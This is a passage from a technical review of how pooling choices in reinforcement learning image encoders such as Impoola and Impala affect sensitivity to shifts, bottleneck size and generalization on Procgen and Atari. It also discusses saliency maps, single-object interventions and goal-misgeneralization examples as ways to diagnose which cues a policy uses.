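where m holds the values of the map and w holds one learned weight per cell. If every weight is 1/64, d[c] is the average that Impoola uses. Nothing keeps the weights equal during training, however, and once they differ, the output depends on where a feature is.

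The table gives the size of the next layer in each network. The sizes for 2×2 pooling and the fourth block follow from the layer shapes, assuming the fourth block also outputs 64 maps.

| Network | Values passed to the next layer | Parameters in that layer | Sensitivity in Bigfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening (Impala) | 4,096 | 1,048,832 | high |
| Fourth block, then flattening | 1,024 | 262,400 | not described |
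| Average pooling to 2×2 | 256 | 65,792 | higher than Impoola |
| Global max pooling | 64 | 16,640 | higher than Impoola |
| Depthwise convolution | 64 | 16,640 | high |
| Global average pooling (Impoola) | 64 | 16,640 | lowest of those described |

Impala's action probabilities changed substantially when the fish moved, while Impoola's stayed fairly stable. Trumpp and colleagues do not rank the sensitivity of 2×2 pooling against max pooling, or of depthwise convolution against Impala. They also do not comment on the map for the network with a fourth block. That network still flattens its feature maps, and in the digit experiments of Myburgh and colleagues sensitivity stayed high until the maps shrank to a single cell, so high sensitivity would be unsurprising.

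The result for max pooling is less obvious, because taking the maximum discards a feature's coordinates just as averaging does. Subsampling may explain the difference. If a shift spreads a feature over two neighbouring cells, changing their values from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, the average stays the same but the maximum falls from 2 to 1.

### Scores on unseen levels

To compare games with different scoring systems, Trumpp and colleagues rescale the return R, which is the total reward in an episode:

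S = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

In the easy version of Bigfish, R_min is 1 and R_max is 40, so a return of 20.5 becomes 0.5. A score of 0 is meant to represent random play but only approximates it. Keshari notes that the R_min values come from agents trained without seeing the image, and found that uniformly random actions score −0.34 in Coinrun. The overall result for the benchmark is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

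By this measure, the largest Impoola scored 17% higher than the largest Impala on unseen levels, with 35% fewer parameters. The Impoola network was four times the standard width, which works out at about 1.59 million parameters, and the Impala network was three times the standard width, or about 2.45 million. The 17% difference therefore reflects wider convolutional layers as well as averaging.

The double-width networks allow a cleaner comparison. Impoola has 409,488 parameters and Impala has 1,441,680, and the entire difference is in the layer after the feature maps. Impoola still did better on unseen levels. The two networks need almost the same computation, because the convolutional layers account for nearly all of it. Poor tuning of Impala is also unlikely to explain the result, since the same learning rate, out of the five tested, worked best for both networks with PPO.

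Impoola's benefit extends beyond unseen levels. In the easy setting, Impala came close to Impoola on the training levels and fell behind mainly on new ones. In the hard setting, Impoola was better on both. It also did better when training drew on the full range of levels, and when DQN replaced PPO. Low sensitivity could explain this, because a policy that treats positions alike can apply what it learns in one part of the screen everywhere else. But the same pattern would appear if Impoola were simply easier to train.

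Trumpp and colleagues also compared Impoola with three earlier methods for improving large networks, each applied to Impala:

- Gradual pruning, which removed 90% of the weights during training, did not improve the scores.
- ReDo, which resets inactive neurons, did not improve them either.
- SoftMoE, which divides the feature maps into pieces called tokens and distributes them among several small networks, brought a clear improvement but remained behind Impoola.

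Pruning failed, which suggests that fewer parameters alone are not enough. However, the method's developers designed it for agents that estimate action values, and Trumpp and colleagues suspect it suits PPO less well.

### The evidence for low sensitivity

The depthwise network provides the most direct evidence that low sensitivity matters. Its linear layer is the same size as Impoola's, but it was highly sensitive and scored much worse than the networks with average pooling. If Impoola succeeded only because its linear layer is smaller, the depthwise network should have scored about as well. This argument appears only in the journal version of the Impoola paper.

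However, the comparison does not isolate sensitivity, because the two networks also train differently. An average gives every cell the same share of the training signal, but the depthwise layer has to learn 64 weights for each feature map, and a cell whose weight is near zero receives almost no signal. Earlier layers then learn little from features at that position. The depthwise network could therefore score badly because it is hard to train, with its high sensitivity as a side effect.

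Average pooling to 2×2 fits the sensitivity explanation better. Trumpp and colleagues tested the variants on ten games, three of them with agent-centred views. In the other seven, 2×2 pooling scored above Impala and below Impoola, as expected if keeping some position information lowers performance somewhat. But the linear layer in the 2×2 variant is also between those of Impala and Impoola in size, so layer size would explain the result equally well.

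As separate evidence, averaging brought its largest gains in games without an agent-centred view, where the same situation can occur at many places on the screen. In an agent-centred game, position in the image already gives position relative to the agent. A flattened network can learn directly to jump when a gap is just right of centre, so sensitivity to position should be less of a handicap.

In the easy setting, Impala had an advantage in Coinrun and Ninja, especially early in training. It had none in Caveflyer, which is also agent-centred. This may be because the agent in Caveflyer can rotate freely, so "ahead" could be any direction in the image.

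Impala's early advantage shrank in the hard setting. In their preprint, Trumpp and colleagues described Impoola's final performance on the agent-centred games as higher than Impala's, but in the journal version they describe the two networks as comparable. The journal wording supports the weaker claim that Impala's use of position gave it no lasting advantage in these games but did not leave it clearly behind Impoola. They suggest that position information helps early in training and later encourages overfitting.

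These comparisons between games are suggestive at best. Only four of the 16 games are agent-centred, and they differ from the others in more ways than their view. The only sensitivity maps are for Bigfish, so nobody has checked whether Impala is more sensitive than Impoola in the other games where it scores lower.

### The bottleneck explanation

Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at global average pooling independently and explain its success differently. They focus on the connection between the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, which they call the bottleneck. With C feature maps of height H and width W, and D units in the next layer, flattening needs H × W × C × D weights and averaging needs C × D. They hypothesize that large networks work well when this connection is low-dimensional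 and well structured. Their hypothesis does not involve translation sensitivity, which they did not measure.

Their main experiments used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 20 Atari games with five seeds per game. Making every layer of an Impala network wider reduced performance. To locate the cause, they widened only the first fully connected layer until the network had as many parameters as the one with every layer widened. Performance fell by almost the same amount, so the problem was mostly in the connection after flattening.

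They then applied pruning and two related methods, which keep only a small share of the weights, to that connection alone. All three worked better there than when applied to the whole network. This complicates the sensitivity explanation, because the pruned network performed better even though it can still respond to position. Pruning removes many of the weights after flattening, but each remaining weight still belongs to a particular position. Without sensitivity maps, it is impossible to tell whether pruning also made these networks less sensitive.

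Global average pooling outperformed all the alternatives tested, including pruning, SoftMoE with a single expert, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer. It also improved Rainbow on all 60 available Atari games and on Procgen. Atari agents play the same games in training and testing, so pooling can help even when there are no unseen levels.

The bottleneck explanation also fits the depthwise result, but only because it requires the connection to be well structured as well as small. Sokar and Castro do not define "well structured" precisely enough to predict that a learned weighted sum would fail. One could argue that Impoola's bottleneck is well structured because it treats all positions alike, in which case the two explanations would be largely the same.

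### Narrowing the network without averaging

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* later tested a narrower bottleneck in a network that still flattens its feature maps, so each position keeps its own weights. Trumpp and colleagues reduced the output of Impala's linear layer from 256 values to 50. With triple-width networks and 96×96 images, this shrinks the layer from about 3.5 million parameters to about 0.7 million.

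The narrower network scored lower on the training levels and higher on unseen ones, with both 64×64 and 96×96 images. Adding layer normalisation and a function that limits the range of the 50 values improved the results further. Trumpp and colleagues conclude that the narrow layer acts as a regulariser, meaning it discourages the network from memorising its training levels, and assume that the same effect partly explains Impoola's success. This is a shift from the 2025 paper, which called low sensitivity a primary contributor to the gains.

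Adding a fourth convolutional block to Impala, which also shrinks the linear layer, helped more than any other change that kept flattening. Stronger downsampling in the first block helped a little. Larger filters expand the receptive field, the part of the image each feature depends on, but leave the linear layer the same size. They reduced performance at 64×64 and did not help at 96×96. The size of the linear layer therefore seems to matter more than the size of the receptive field, although Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the fourth block helps by changing both.

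None of these networks matched Impoola. Narrowing Impoola's output to 50 values lowered its training scores and slightly improved its test scores at 96×96. So a narrow bottleneck can explain part of the gain, but something else about averaging must explain the rest. That could be low sensitivity, easier training, or the much smaller linear layer, which has 24,832 parameters in the triple-width Impoola.

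### Dormant neurons

Pooling also affects how much of the network the agent uses. Trumpp and colleagues began to examine flattening after an accidental finding. While testing pruning, they reduced only Impala's linear layer to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still performed well. They then looked in Impala for dormant neurons, which are neurons whose output stays close to zero, and found them especially common in that layer.

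The measurements during training did not point clearly to the linear layer. Impala's linear layer started with a larger share of dormant neurons than Impoola's, but the shares became equal as training continued. The lasting difference was in the second convolutional layer, where the share rose in Impala and fell in Impoola.

In the 2026 experiments, Impala again had the most dormant neurons in early convolutional layers, inside the first block. A shortcut connection lets information bypass these layers, and Trumpp and colleagues infer that the network was passing its input along nearly unchanged. They suspect that the oversized linear layer disrupts the training signal reaching the early layers. In the easy setting, Impala's share of dormant neurons rose with image resolution, while Impoola's stayed lower and more stable.

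Sokar and Castro found a different pattern in their enlarged networks on Atari, where the fully connected layer had the most dormant neurons and the convolutional layers had few. Their agents used a different learning algorithm and a much wider fully connected layer, so the two results need not conflict. Together, though, the results make it harder to attribute Impoola's success to one particular group of inactive neurons.

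ReDo is a more direct test because it resets dormant neurons during training. If these neurons were the main reason for Impala's lower scores, resetting them should have helped, but it did not improve Impala's results on Procgen. The test is imperfect because ReDo, like pruning, comes from work on value-based agents. Still, the result is easier to explain if dormant neurons are mostly a symptom of poor training.

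### The older Nature-CNN

Averaging did not help Nature-CNN, an older network with only three convolutional layers, when Trumpp and colleagues tested it on ten Procgen games during peer review. At double width, averaging cut the linear layer from 262,400 parameters to 16,640 and the whole network from 342,448 to 96,688. They suggest that Nature-CNN was already too small and shallow, so removing parameters did more harm than good.

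The Bigfish result is particularly uninformative about whether lower sensitivity helps an agent play. All versions of Nature-CNN scored about 0.01 or less, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, so they had barely learned the game.

Nature-CNN's limited receptive field is another possible reason. With the usual filter sizes of 8, 4 and 3 pixels and steps of 4, 2 and 1, each final feature depends on a region 36 pixels wide. If food is 45 pixels to the player's right, no single feature can respond to both. A flattened network can combine a feature for the player with one for the food, because flattening preserves their positions. Averaging discards those positions before the network can compare them. Impala's final features can depend on the whole image, so Impoola does not have this limitation. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, averaging should hurt most when the important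 objects are far apart.

Sokar and Castro found the opposite on Atari, where averaging significantly improved the same type of three-layer network. Their agents used Rainbow and trained for 200 million steps instead of 25 million, and their fully connected layer was usually four times its standard width, which leaves more room for improvement. The contrast suggests that the benefit of averaging depends partly on the connection's original size, which is easier to explain by the bottleneck than by sensitivity.

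### Max pooling and coordinates

In *Hadamax Encoding*, Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025) argue for max pooling instead. They reason that an agent's value estimates should respond strongly to the most important features, and that averaging "smoothens out feature importance". For example, if a projectile activates only one cell of a feature map, averaging over 8×8 cells reduces that activation to 1/64 of its strength.

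The Hadamax network has three convolutional stages. Each stage computes two sets of features in parallel, multiplies them value by value, and keeps the largest result in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). Across 57 Atari games, the network improved the median score of a recent DQN-like algorithm by 80%. When components were removed one at a time, removing max pooling hurt performance most. The version without max pooling still shrank its feature maps by moving the filters in larger steps, so the experiment compares two ways of shrinking the maps.

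Hadamax is consistent with the result for global max pooling in Bigfish. It pools only within small neighbourhoods and then flattens the feature maps, so each position still gets its own weights. Its success shows that a network can make large gains without discarding position, at least in games where the agent does not face new levels. Kooi and colleagues also found that less than 8% of neurons in the final hidden layer were inactive, both with and without their changes, and they do not think the small difference between the two explains the improvement.

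Sokar and Castro compared the two global operations on their 20 Atari games, and averaging did better than taking the maximum. They suggest that an average retains more information because every cell contributes to it. The result agrees with the ordering of the Bigfish maps, but it does not show that lower sensitivity is the reason for the better scores.

Robot control provides an example in which keeping position is useful. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares four ways of summarising the feature maps of a network that controls a robot arm: average pooling, max pooling, no pooling and spatial softmax. Spatial softmax turns each feature map into a pair of coordinates:

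x[c] = Σ_i Σ_j p[c, i, j] · j and y[c] = Σ_i Σ_j p[c, i, j] · i

where p is the softmax of the values in map c, taken over all its cells. If a feature moves one column to the right, x[c] rises by about one. The experiments suggest that these coordinates preserve spatial cues that help the robot.

With 64 maps, spatial softmax outputs 128 numbers, two coordinates per map, so it is a small, well-structured bottleneck that is sensitive to position by design. That sensitivity suits a robot arm that has to reach a particular place, but not a fish in open water. Low sensitivity is therefore an advantage only in tasks like Bigfish, whereas a good bottleneck might help in both kinds of task.

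### Higher image resolution

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* also tests how the two networks perform with more detailed images. Trumpp and colleagues modified Procgen to draw the same scenes at resolutions from 48×48 to 112×112 pixels. The field of view stays the same, so a larger image adds detail without showing more of the level.

Impoola's best test score was 0.674, at four times the standard width and 112×112 pixels. That is 28% higher than Impala's best score of 0.527, at the same width and 80×80 pixels. Impoola improved steadily with resolution at every width, while Impala gained little and then declined. In the hard setting, however, both networks did better at 96×96 than at 64×64.

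Part of this difference comes from the size of the linear layer. Doubling the resolution roughly quadruples Impala's layer, while Impoola's stays the same size. Because the layer size changes along with the image, the comparison by itself is weak evidence about sensitivity. There are no sensitivity maps at the higher resolutions. Making them would require larger offsets, since a shift of 8 pixels in a 64-pixel image corresponds to 14 pixels in a 112-pixel image.

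The largest gains from higher resolution came in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and Starpilot. In Ninja, which has an agent-centred view, higher resolution helped Impoola overtake Impala. Ninja's view is agent-centred at every resolution, so the type of view alone cannot determine which network does better.

Trumpp and colleagues used saliency maps to see which parts of the image affected the policy in Starpilot. For each frame, they calculated how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the log-probability of an action. They rescaled these values from 0 to 1 and counted pixels above 0.1 as influential. Their sparsity measure is the share of pixels at or below that threshold, so a higher value means the policy depends on a smaller part of the image.

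Impoola's sparsity rose from about 0.72 at 64×64 to 0.82 at 112×112, which means the share of influential pixels fell from about 28% to 18%. Their number still rose from about 1,150 to 2,260 because the larger image has three times as many pixels. Impoola's influential pixels were concentrated around the agent, nearby enemies and projectiles. Impala's sparsity stayed about the same on unseen levels, and its influential pixels remained scattered.

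These results support the idea that Impoola makes better use of fine detail, but they do not measure how it responds to shifts. A policy that depends only on the pixels of the agent and its enemies could still choose a different action when all of them move, while one that responds to many background pixels could keep the same action. Using a different saliency method, Sokar and Castro also found that pooling focused a network on relevant parts of Atari images, and they interpreted this as evidence for a better bottleneck.

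### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest new experiment is to map the sensitivity of the flattened Impala network whose linear layer outputs 50 values. If it is as sensitive as ordinary Impala, its better test scores must come from something other than low sensitivity. If it is less sensitive, the experiment can't separate the effect of the narrow layer from the effect of the reduced sensitivity.

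A second proposal is to restore position information to Impoola by adding two channels to the input image, one with each pixel's horizontal coordinate and the other with its vertical coordinate. This leaves the linear layer the same size and, at double width, adds only 576 weights, all in the first convolutional layer. The network can then learn features such as "food near the left edge", which averaging does not remove. If sensitivity rises and test scores fall, the case that low sensitivity explains the better scores becomes much stronger. If the map barely changes, the network has ignored the coordinates and the experiment is uninformative.

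The depthwise network allows a more gradual test. During training, the experimenter penalises the differences between the 64 weights for each feature map:

penalty = λ Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (w[c, i, j] − w̄[c])²

where w̄[c] is the mean weight for map c and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary depthwise network, and with a very large λ it behaves almost like Impoola. The linear layer has 16,640 parameters throughout. Training networks at several values of λ would show whether scores rise steadily as sensitivity falls.

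Each map also needs a control for policies that react weakly to any change in the image, as undecided policies do. Average pooling made Alabau-Bosque and colleagues' image classifiers less sensitive to shifts but gave no advantage when the images were rotated or resized. A comparable control in Bigfish is to change the background while the fish stay still. If Impoola's action probabilities also change much less than Impala's in that test, Impoola's map reflects a policy that is less responsive in general as well as its tolerance of shifts.

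## What a map can and cannot show about the cues a policy uses

The axes of a sensitivity map are offsets, not places on the screen. A bright cell in the upper right corner means that the action probabilities changed a lot when all the fish moved up and to the right, not that the upper right of the image influenced the policy. The map tests whether the policy depends on objects' absolute positions in the image. Because a scene shift keeps the distances between objects the same, the map does not test how the policy uses their relative positions.

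### A guide to map patterns

Each pattern in a map has several possible causes. For each pattern, the table gives one interpretation, an alternative explanation, and a proposed check that could help tell them apart.

| Pattern | Possible reading | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low everywhere | Absolute position has little effect | The policy reacts weakly to any change, or the average hides a few decisive frames | Move one object alone and inspect the highest scores |
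| Steep rise around the centre | The policy depends on exact pixel positions | Each move changes the contrast along the fish's outlines | Change the background while the fish stay still |
| Horizontal and vertical shifts differ | One coordinate matters more than the other | The background has bands, so contrast changes more in one direction | Repeat the test on a plain background |
| Repeating pattern | Subsampling in the network | The background or the game's own grid repeats | See whether the spacing changes with the background or grid |
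| Rise only at large offsets | The policy uses rough position | The policy reacts correctly to the edge of the playfield | Group the scores by distance to the edge |

A map can slope smoothly even when the policy switches abruptly between actions. Suppose a policy always swims up when its fish is left of column 32 and down otherwise, and the fish is equally likely to start in any of the 22 central columns. Each frame in which a shift moves the fish across that line scores 2, and the rest score 0. A shift of one pixel to the right does this in 1 of 22 frames, for an average of 0.09, and a shift of eight pixels does it in 8 of 22, for an average of 0.73. The map therefore rises steadily to the left and right and stays at zero for purely vertical shifts. The switch is visible in the individual scores, which are all either 0 or 2.

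A map that is low everywhere can be misread in the opposite way, because the policy may still behave very differently on the two sides of the screen. Suppose the probability of "left" falls evenly from 0.9 at the left border to 0.1 at the right border, and the remaining probability goes to "right". An eight-pixel shift scores only 0.20, but a move across the whole screen would score 1.6. A low map shows only that the policy tolerates shifts up to the largest offset tested.

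A difference between horizontal and vertical shifts need not come from the game. Lee, Yang and Wang also found one in photograph classifiers.

The spacing of a repeating pattern is the best clue to its cause. Impala's and Impoola's pooling steps should produce dips at multiples of two, four or eight pixels. The Maze game fits a grid of 25×25 cells into a 64-pixel image, so each cell is about 2.6 pixels wide. Most shifts would put the maze's walls where they never appear in play, so scores might dip at about three, five and eight pixels, which are close to one, two and three whole cells.

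A rise at large offsets in Bigfish could come from fish other than the player. The protocol keeps the player at least 13 pixels from the border, but other fish can be as close as two pixels. Fish enter and leave at the edges of the screen, so the policy may respond differently to a fish there even if the player's position has no effect.

### Misleading low and high scores

A policy can have a sensitivity score of zero at every offset either because it uses the whole image and tolerates every shift or because it ignores the image. A policy that gives all actions similar probabilities can also score close to zero. If a policy plays the game well, it must use some of the image, but it may still ignore most of it.

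A high score can be correct near the edge of the playfield, where a shift can change the best action. Before calling a high score a fault, the experimenter needs a separate reason to believe the best action stayed the same.

Even a map that is low for good reasons does not show which object the policy relies on. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an example in Pong, where each player moves a paddle to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent constantly follows the ball, so an agent can learn to place its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. If the ball and both paddles move up five pixels, an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent should each choose the same action as before, so shifting the whole scene cannot distinguish them.

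### Moving one object at a time

Moving only the opponent's paddle does distinguish the two agents, because only the agent that follows the opponent changes its action. If only the ball moves, only the agent that follows the ball changes its action.

The same kind of shift can serve as a positive control, a test in which a working policy should react. In Bigfish, the experimenter could move a nearby predator from the player's left to its right and leave everything else in place. If the action probabilities barely change, a low score for the scene shift is not evidence of useful invariance. Trumpp and colleagues did not include this control. It would require the game engine to draw each fish separately from the others and from the background.

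Suppose two policies both average 0.10 for scene shifts, but when only the predator moves, the first averages 0.90 and the second 0.12. The first responds to the predator and is largely insensitive to where the encounter takes place, while the second hardly responds to either change. Dividing the scene score by the single-object score gives 0.11 for the first and 0.83 for the second. Because an undecided policy tends to score low on both tests, the ratio also reduces the effect of indecision, but doesn't eliminate it.

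A weakness of shifting a single object is that it changes both the object's place in the image and its distances to all the other objects. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call this a "fat-hand" intervention because it alters more than the experimenter intended. Their example is moving the agent to a new position. They contrast it with a semantics-preserving intervention, which changes the state of the game but keeps the relationship of interest, as a scene shift in open water does. Using both shifts helps because if a policy reacts when one fish moves but not when all of them move, relative position is the more likely cue.

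### The jumping task

A test is easier to judge when the correct answer is certain. Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018), in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, built a game where it is. A grey rectangle moves along a floor towards a white obstacle on a black screen of 60×60 pixels. The agent can either move right by one pixel or jump. A jump clears the obstacle from only one exact distance, so nothing else about the scene should affect when to jump.

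The levels differ in the height of the floor and the position of the obstacle. Of the 1,271 possible combinations, the researchers used 6 for training and the rest for testing. An agent can master six levels without learning the correct rule by recognising each level from the obstacle's coordinates and memorising where on the screen to jump. The table shows how moving objects sideways in the frame just before the jump would affect each of four possible rules.

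| Rule the agent has learned | Agent and obstacle both move | Only the agent moves | Only the obstacle moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the correct distance | Still jumps | Stops jumping | Stops jumping |
| Recognise the level, then jump at a memorised place | Usually stops jumping | Stops jumping | Usually stops jumping |
| Jump at one memorised place, whatever the obstacle | Stops jumping | Stops jumping | Still jumps |
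| Always move right | Still moves right | Still moves right | Still moves right |

The experimenter needs to test both moving the two objects together and moving only one. Moving both distinguishes the correct rule from the memorised ones, but not from "always move right", because both of those rules score zero. Moving one object distinguishes the correct rule from "always move right", but does not reliably distinguish it from a memorised list of levels.

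Tachet des Combes and colleagues measured success on new levels and did not make sensitivity maps. Their agents solved all 6 training levels but only 36 of the 1,265 test levels, or 2.8%. The researchers then trained agents with the game screen placed inside a larger black image of 80×80 pixels, at a random position that stayed fixed for the whole episode. These agents solved up to 1,263 test levels and could also jump over two obstacles in a row, which they had never seen in training.

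The larger image only made absolute position a poor guide to when to jump, without adding any new distances between the rectangle and the obstacle. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the original agents had relied on absolute position, and that breaking this dependence helps when the correct rule depends on relative position.

Changing the network did not have the same effect. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tried max-pooling at different depths and removed the fully connected layers, and neither change improved results on new levels. They started from the same three-layer design as Nature-CNN, which also gained nothing from average pooling in Procgen. A network that discards some position information can evidently still learn a rule that works only on its training levels.

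In this game, an average can also hide a fatal error. Suppose the agent makes 20 decisions before the obstacle, 19 to move right and 1 to jump. If a shift makes an otherwise certain policy miss the jump, that frame scores 2 and the other 19 score 0. The mean is only 0.10, although the agent crashes every time. A map made only from frames just before a jump would show a score of 2.

### CoinRun and the habit of moving right

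Some learned habits look positional but do not depend on position in the image. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version of the Procgen game Coinrun in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

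The agents might have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. This supports the explanation that the agents learned to run to the right.

A shift test would probably miss this habit. CoinRun has an agent-centred view, so the habit cannot depend on where the agent appears in the image. A policy that always prefers "right" gives the same action probabilities before and after a shift. Although the agent runs past the coin, the policy's map would have low values everywhere, like the map of a policy that tolerates shifts perfectly.

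Moving the coin alone is much more informative. If the coin moves from the agent's right to its left, a policy that seeks coins should respond and one that always goes right should not, so a low score in this test reveals the fault. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that the agents could learn to seek the coin once the two cues no longer always coincided.

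### The maze agent and the top right corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents often went to the corner anyway. The habit weakened as the researchers varied the cheese's position over a larger area during training, but it persisted until that area was quite large.

Maze has a fixed view, so this habit could depend on image position. But the agent could also be heading for the maze's own corner, wherever it appears, or prefer going up and right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* and noted that the game pads smaller mazes. The corner's position in the image therefore varies with maze size, which makes a fixed image position a less reliable cue.

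The padding leaves room to shift a small maze, with the agent and the cheese, without pushing anything out of view. If the agent is heading for a fixed place in the image, its action should change when the shift moves it past that place. If it is heading for the maze's own corner or just prefers going up and right, its action should stay the same.

If a policy heads for a fixed place near the top right of the image, that place is still up and to the right of an agent at the bottom left of the maze after an eight-pixel shift. The route may not change at all, so the score can be near zero. A small shift can reverse the direction only when the agent is near that place. An average over the whole maze could easily hide this behavior, so the test should include enough frames in which the agent is close to the corner.

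Mini and colleagues found that in mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It did so more often when the cheese was close, and straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. Moving only the cheese can therefore have a large effect in one maze and almost none in another, so reporting the result by distance would be more useful than reporting a single average.

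They also made a kind of single-object shift inside the network. Eleven of the 128 feature maps at one layer appeared to track the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the values in these maps with values from another maze, then checked the agent's most probable action at the point where it had to choose. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference shows that these maps influence the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, though the 11% shows that they also carry some other information.

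### Saliency maps

Saliency maps show which parts of an image affect a network's output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the methods for making them into three groups. Gradient methods include the one that Trumpp and colleagues used for Starpilot. Perturbation methods blur or cover part of the image and measure the effect. Attention methods use weights that the network itself assigns to regions of the image.

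Saliency maps and shift tests reveal different things about a policy. In the jumping task, an agent that judges the distance and one that memorises levels both need to detect the rectangle and the obstacle, so their saliency maps could look the same. A scene shift would distinguish them. In Pong, however, a saliency map can suggest that the opponent's paddle matters, which a scene shift cannot.

A gradient is also a poor guide to what happens when an object moves. It describes the effect of very small colour changes, and even a one-pixel move can change some pixels far more than that. Blurring doesn't test movement either, because it makes an object harder to detect but leaves it in the same place. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate network, VisionMask, to produce saliency maps, and reports that they reflect the agent's decisions more faithfully than those of five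 other methods. But a more faithful map still doesn't show how the agent would respond if an important object moved.

Langosco and colleagues made gradient saliency maps for the part of a Coinrun agent's network that estimates future reward. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the maps alone could not rule out that the coin mattered too. So the researchers compared the network's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin, and found that the coin made no clear difference.

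### Counterfactual tests of saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims, across 11 papers, that used saliency maps to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents. Only 3 of these claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of the game and drawing new saliency maps.

One test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the highlight should follow the gap when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern, so the saliency of the gap depended on where it was on the screen. The experiment measured saliency, not action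 probabilities, so it does not show how much the agent's choices would have changed.

The other tests used Amidar, a game in which the player travels along a grid of paths and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often highly salient. Atrey and colleagues froze it, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the effects on reward and on saliency was at most 0.27. They also varied the enemies' distance from the player, because nearby enemies had seemed more salient, and found almost no relation between distance and saliency. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot confirm them.

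Later work has tied saliency more closely to behaviour. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and tracked the totals during training. In Breakout, about 60% of the total fell on the bricks for DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN. For PPO and a similar algorithm, A2C, it was about 20%. The researchers then recoloured the bricks and measured

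Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original

where r is the average reward. A value of −1 means that the agent lost all its reward. DQN and QR-DQN came close to −1, while PPO and A2C stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of them. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance of DQN and QR-DQN on the bricks.

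Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls. When agents could reach only one ball, they usually went for the one with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. Saliency can therefore predict which object matters, at least when researchers measure it systematically and check it against behaviour. However, the Breakout test changed colour but not position, so the robust PPO agents could still be sensitive to shifts.

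### Changing the state of the game

Tests that change the game can also measure what an agent does next. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a version of Amidar that let them alter one element at a time. They moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, removed enemies, added or filled in path segments, or started the player somewhere new. Each change produced a plausible situation that the agent could not have met in training.

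Changing only one element makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. If a human plays first and then hands control to the policy, the player, the enemies and the filled segments may all be in unfamiliar places. A drop in reward would not show which of them was responsible.

The agent, an improved form of DQN, did especially badly when the player started in a new place or when some segments were already filled in. It often stood still until an enemy caught it. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though this brought the agent closer to finishing the level. Difficulty does not explain the failures at new starting places, because an agent trained with such starts earned 90% as much as the original agent did in the normal game.

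Moving the player's starting place is a single-object shift. It changes the player's position on the screen and also its distances to the enemies and the unfilled segments, so the result does not show whether the agent relies on absolute or relative position. The agent had also always started from the same place, and may have memorised a route. Training with 50 random actions at the start of each episode nearly doubled the reward in the altered games, which fits this explanation.

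More recent agents have similar weaknesses. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. The agents' performance fell sharply across several algorithms and network designs, but people's did not. An easier game should not need more skill, so the drop points to reliance on a shortcut. The results do not show whether that shortcut involves absolute position, but shifting the scene could help to test this.

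## When changed action probabilities cost reward

A sensitivity score measures how far a policy's action probabilities move, but not whether they move towards better or worse actions. Two shifts with the same score can therefore have very different effects on reward.

### The cost of one changed decision

Suppose a shift affects a single decision and the agent sees normal images from then on. The expected loss of future reward is

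loss = Σ_a (p(a) − q(a)) · Q(s, a)

where p and q are the action probabilities for the base and shifted images. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy.

For example, an agent might control a fish with food above it and to its right, and a predator to its left. "Up" is worth 10 points, "right" 9.9 and "left" 2. If a shift in the image moves 0.4 of the probability from "up" to "right", the L1 score is 0.8 and the agent loses 0.04 points. If a shift moves 0.1 from "up" to "left", the score is only 0.2, a quarter as large, but the agent loses 0.8 points, 20 times as much.

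The loss cannot exceed the total variation distance multiplied by the gap in value between the best and worst actions. In open water that gap may be close to zero, so the loss is close to zero too, even when the sensitivity score is very high. The loss can also be negative, because a shift sometimes makes the policy more likely to choose a better action.

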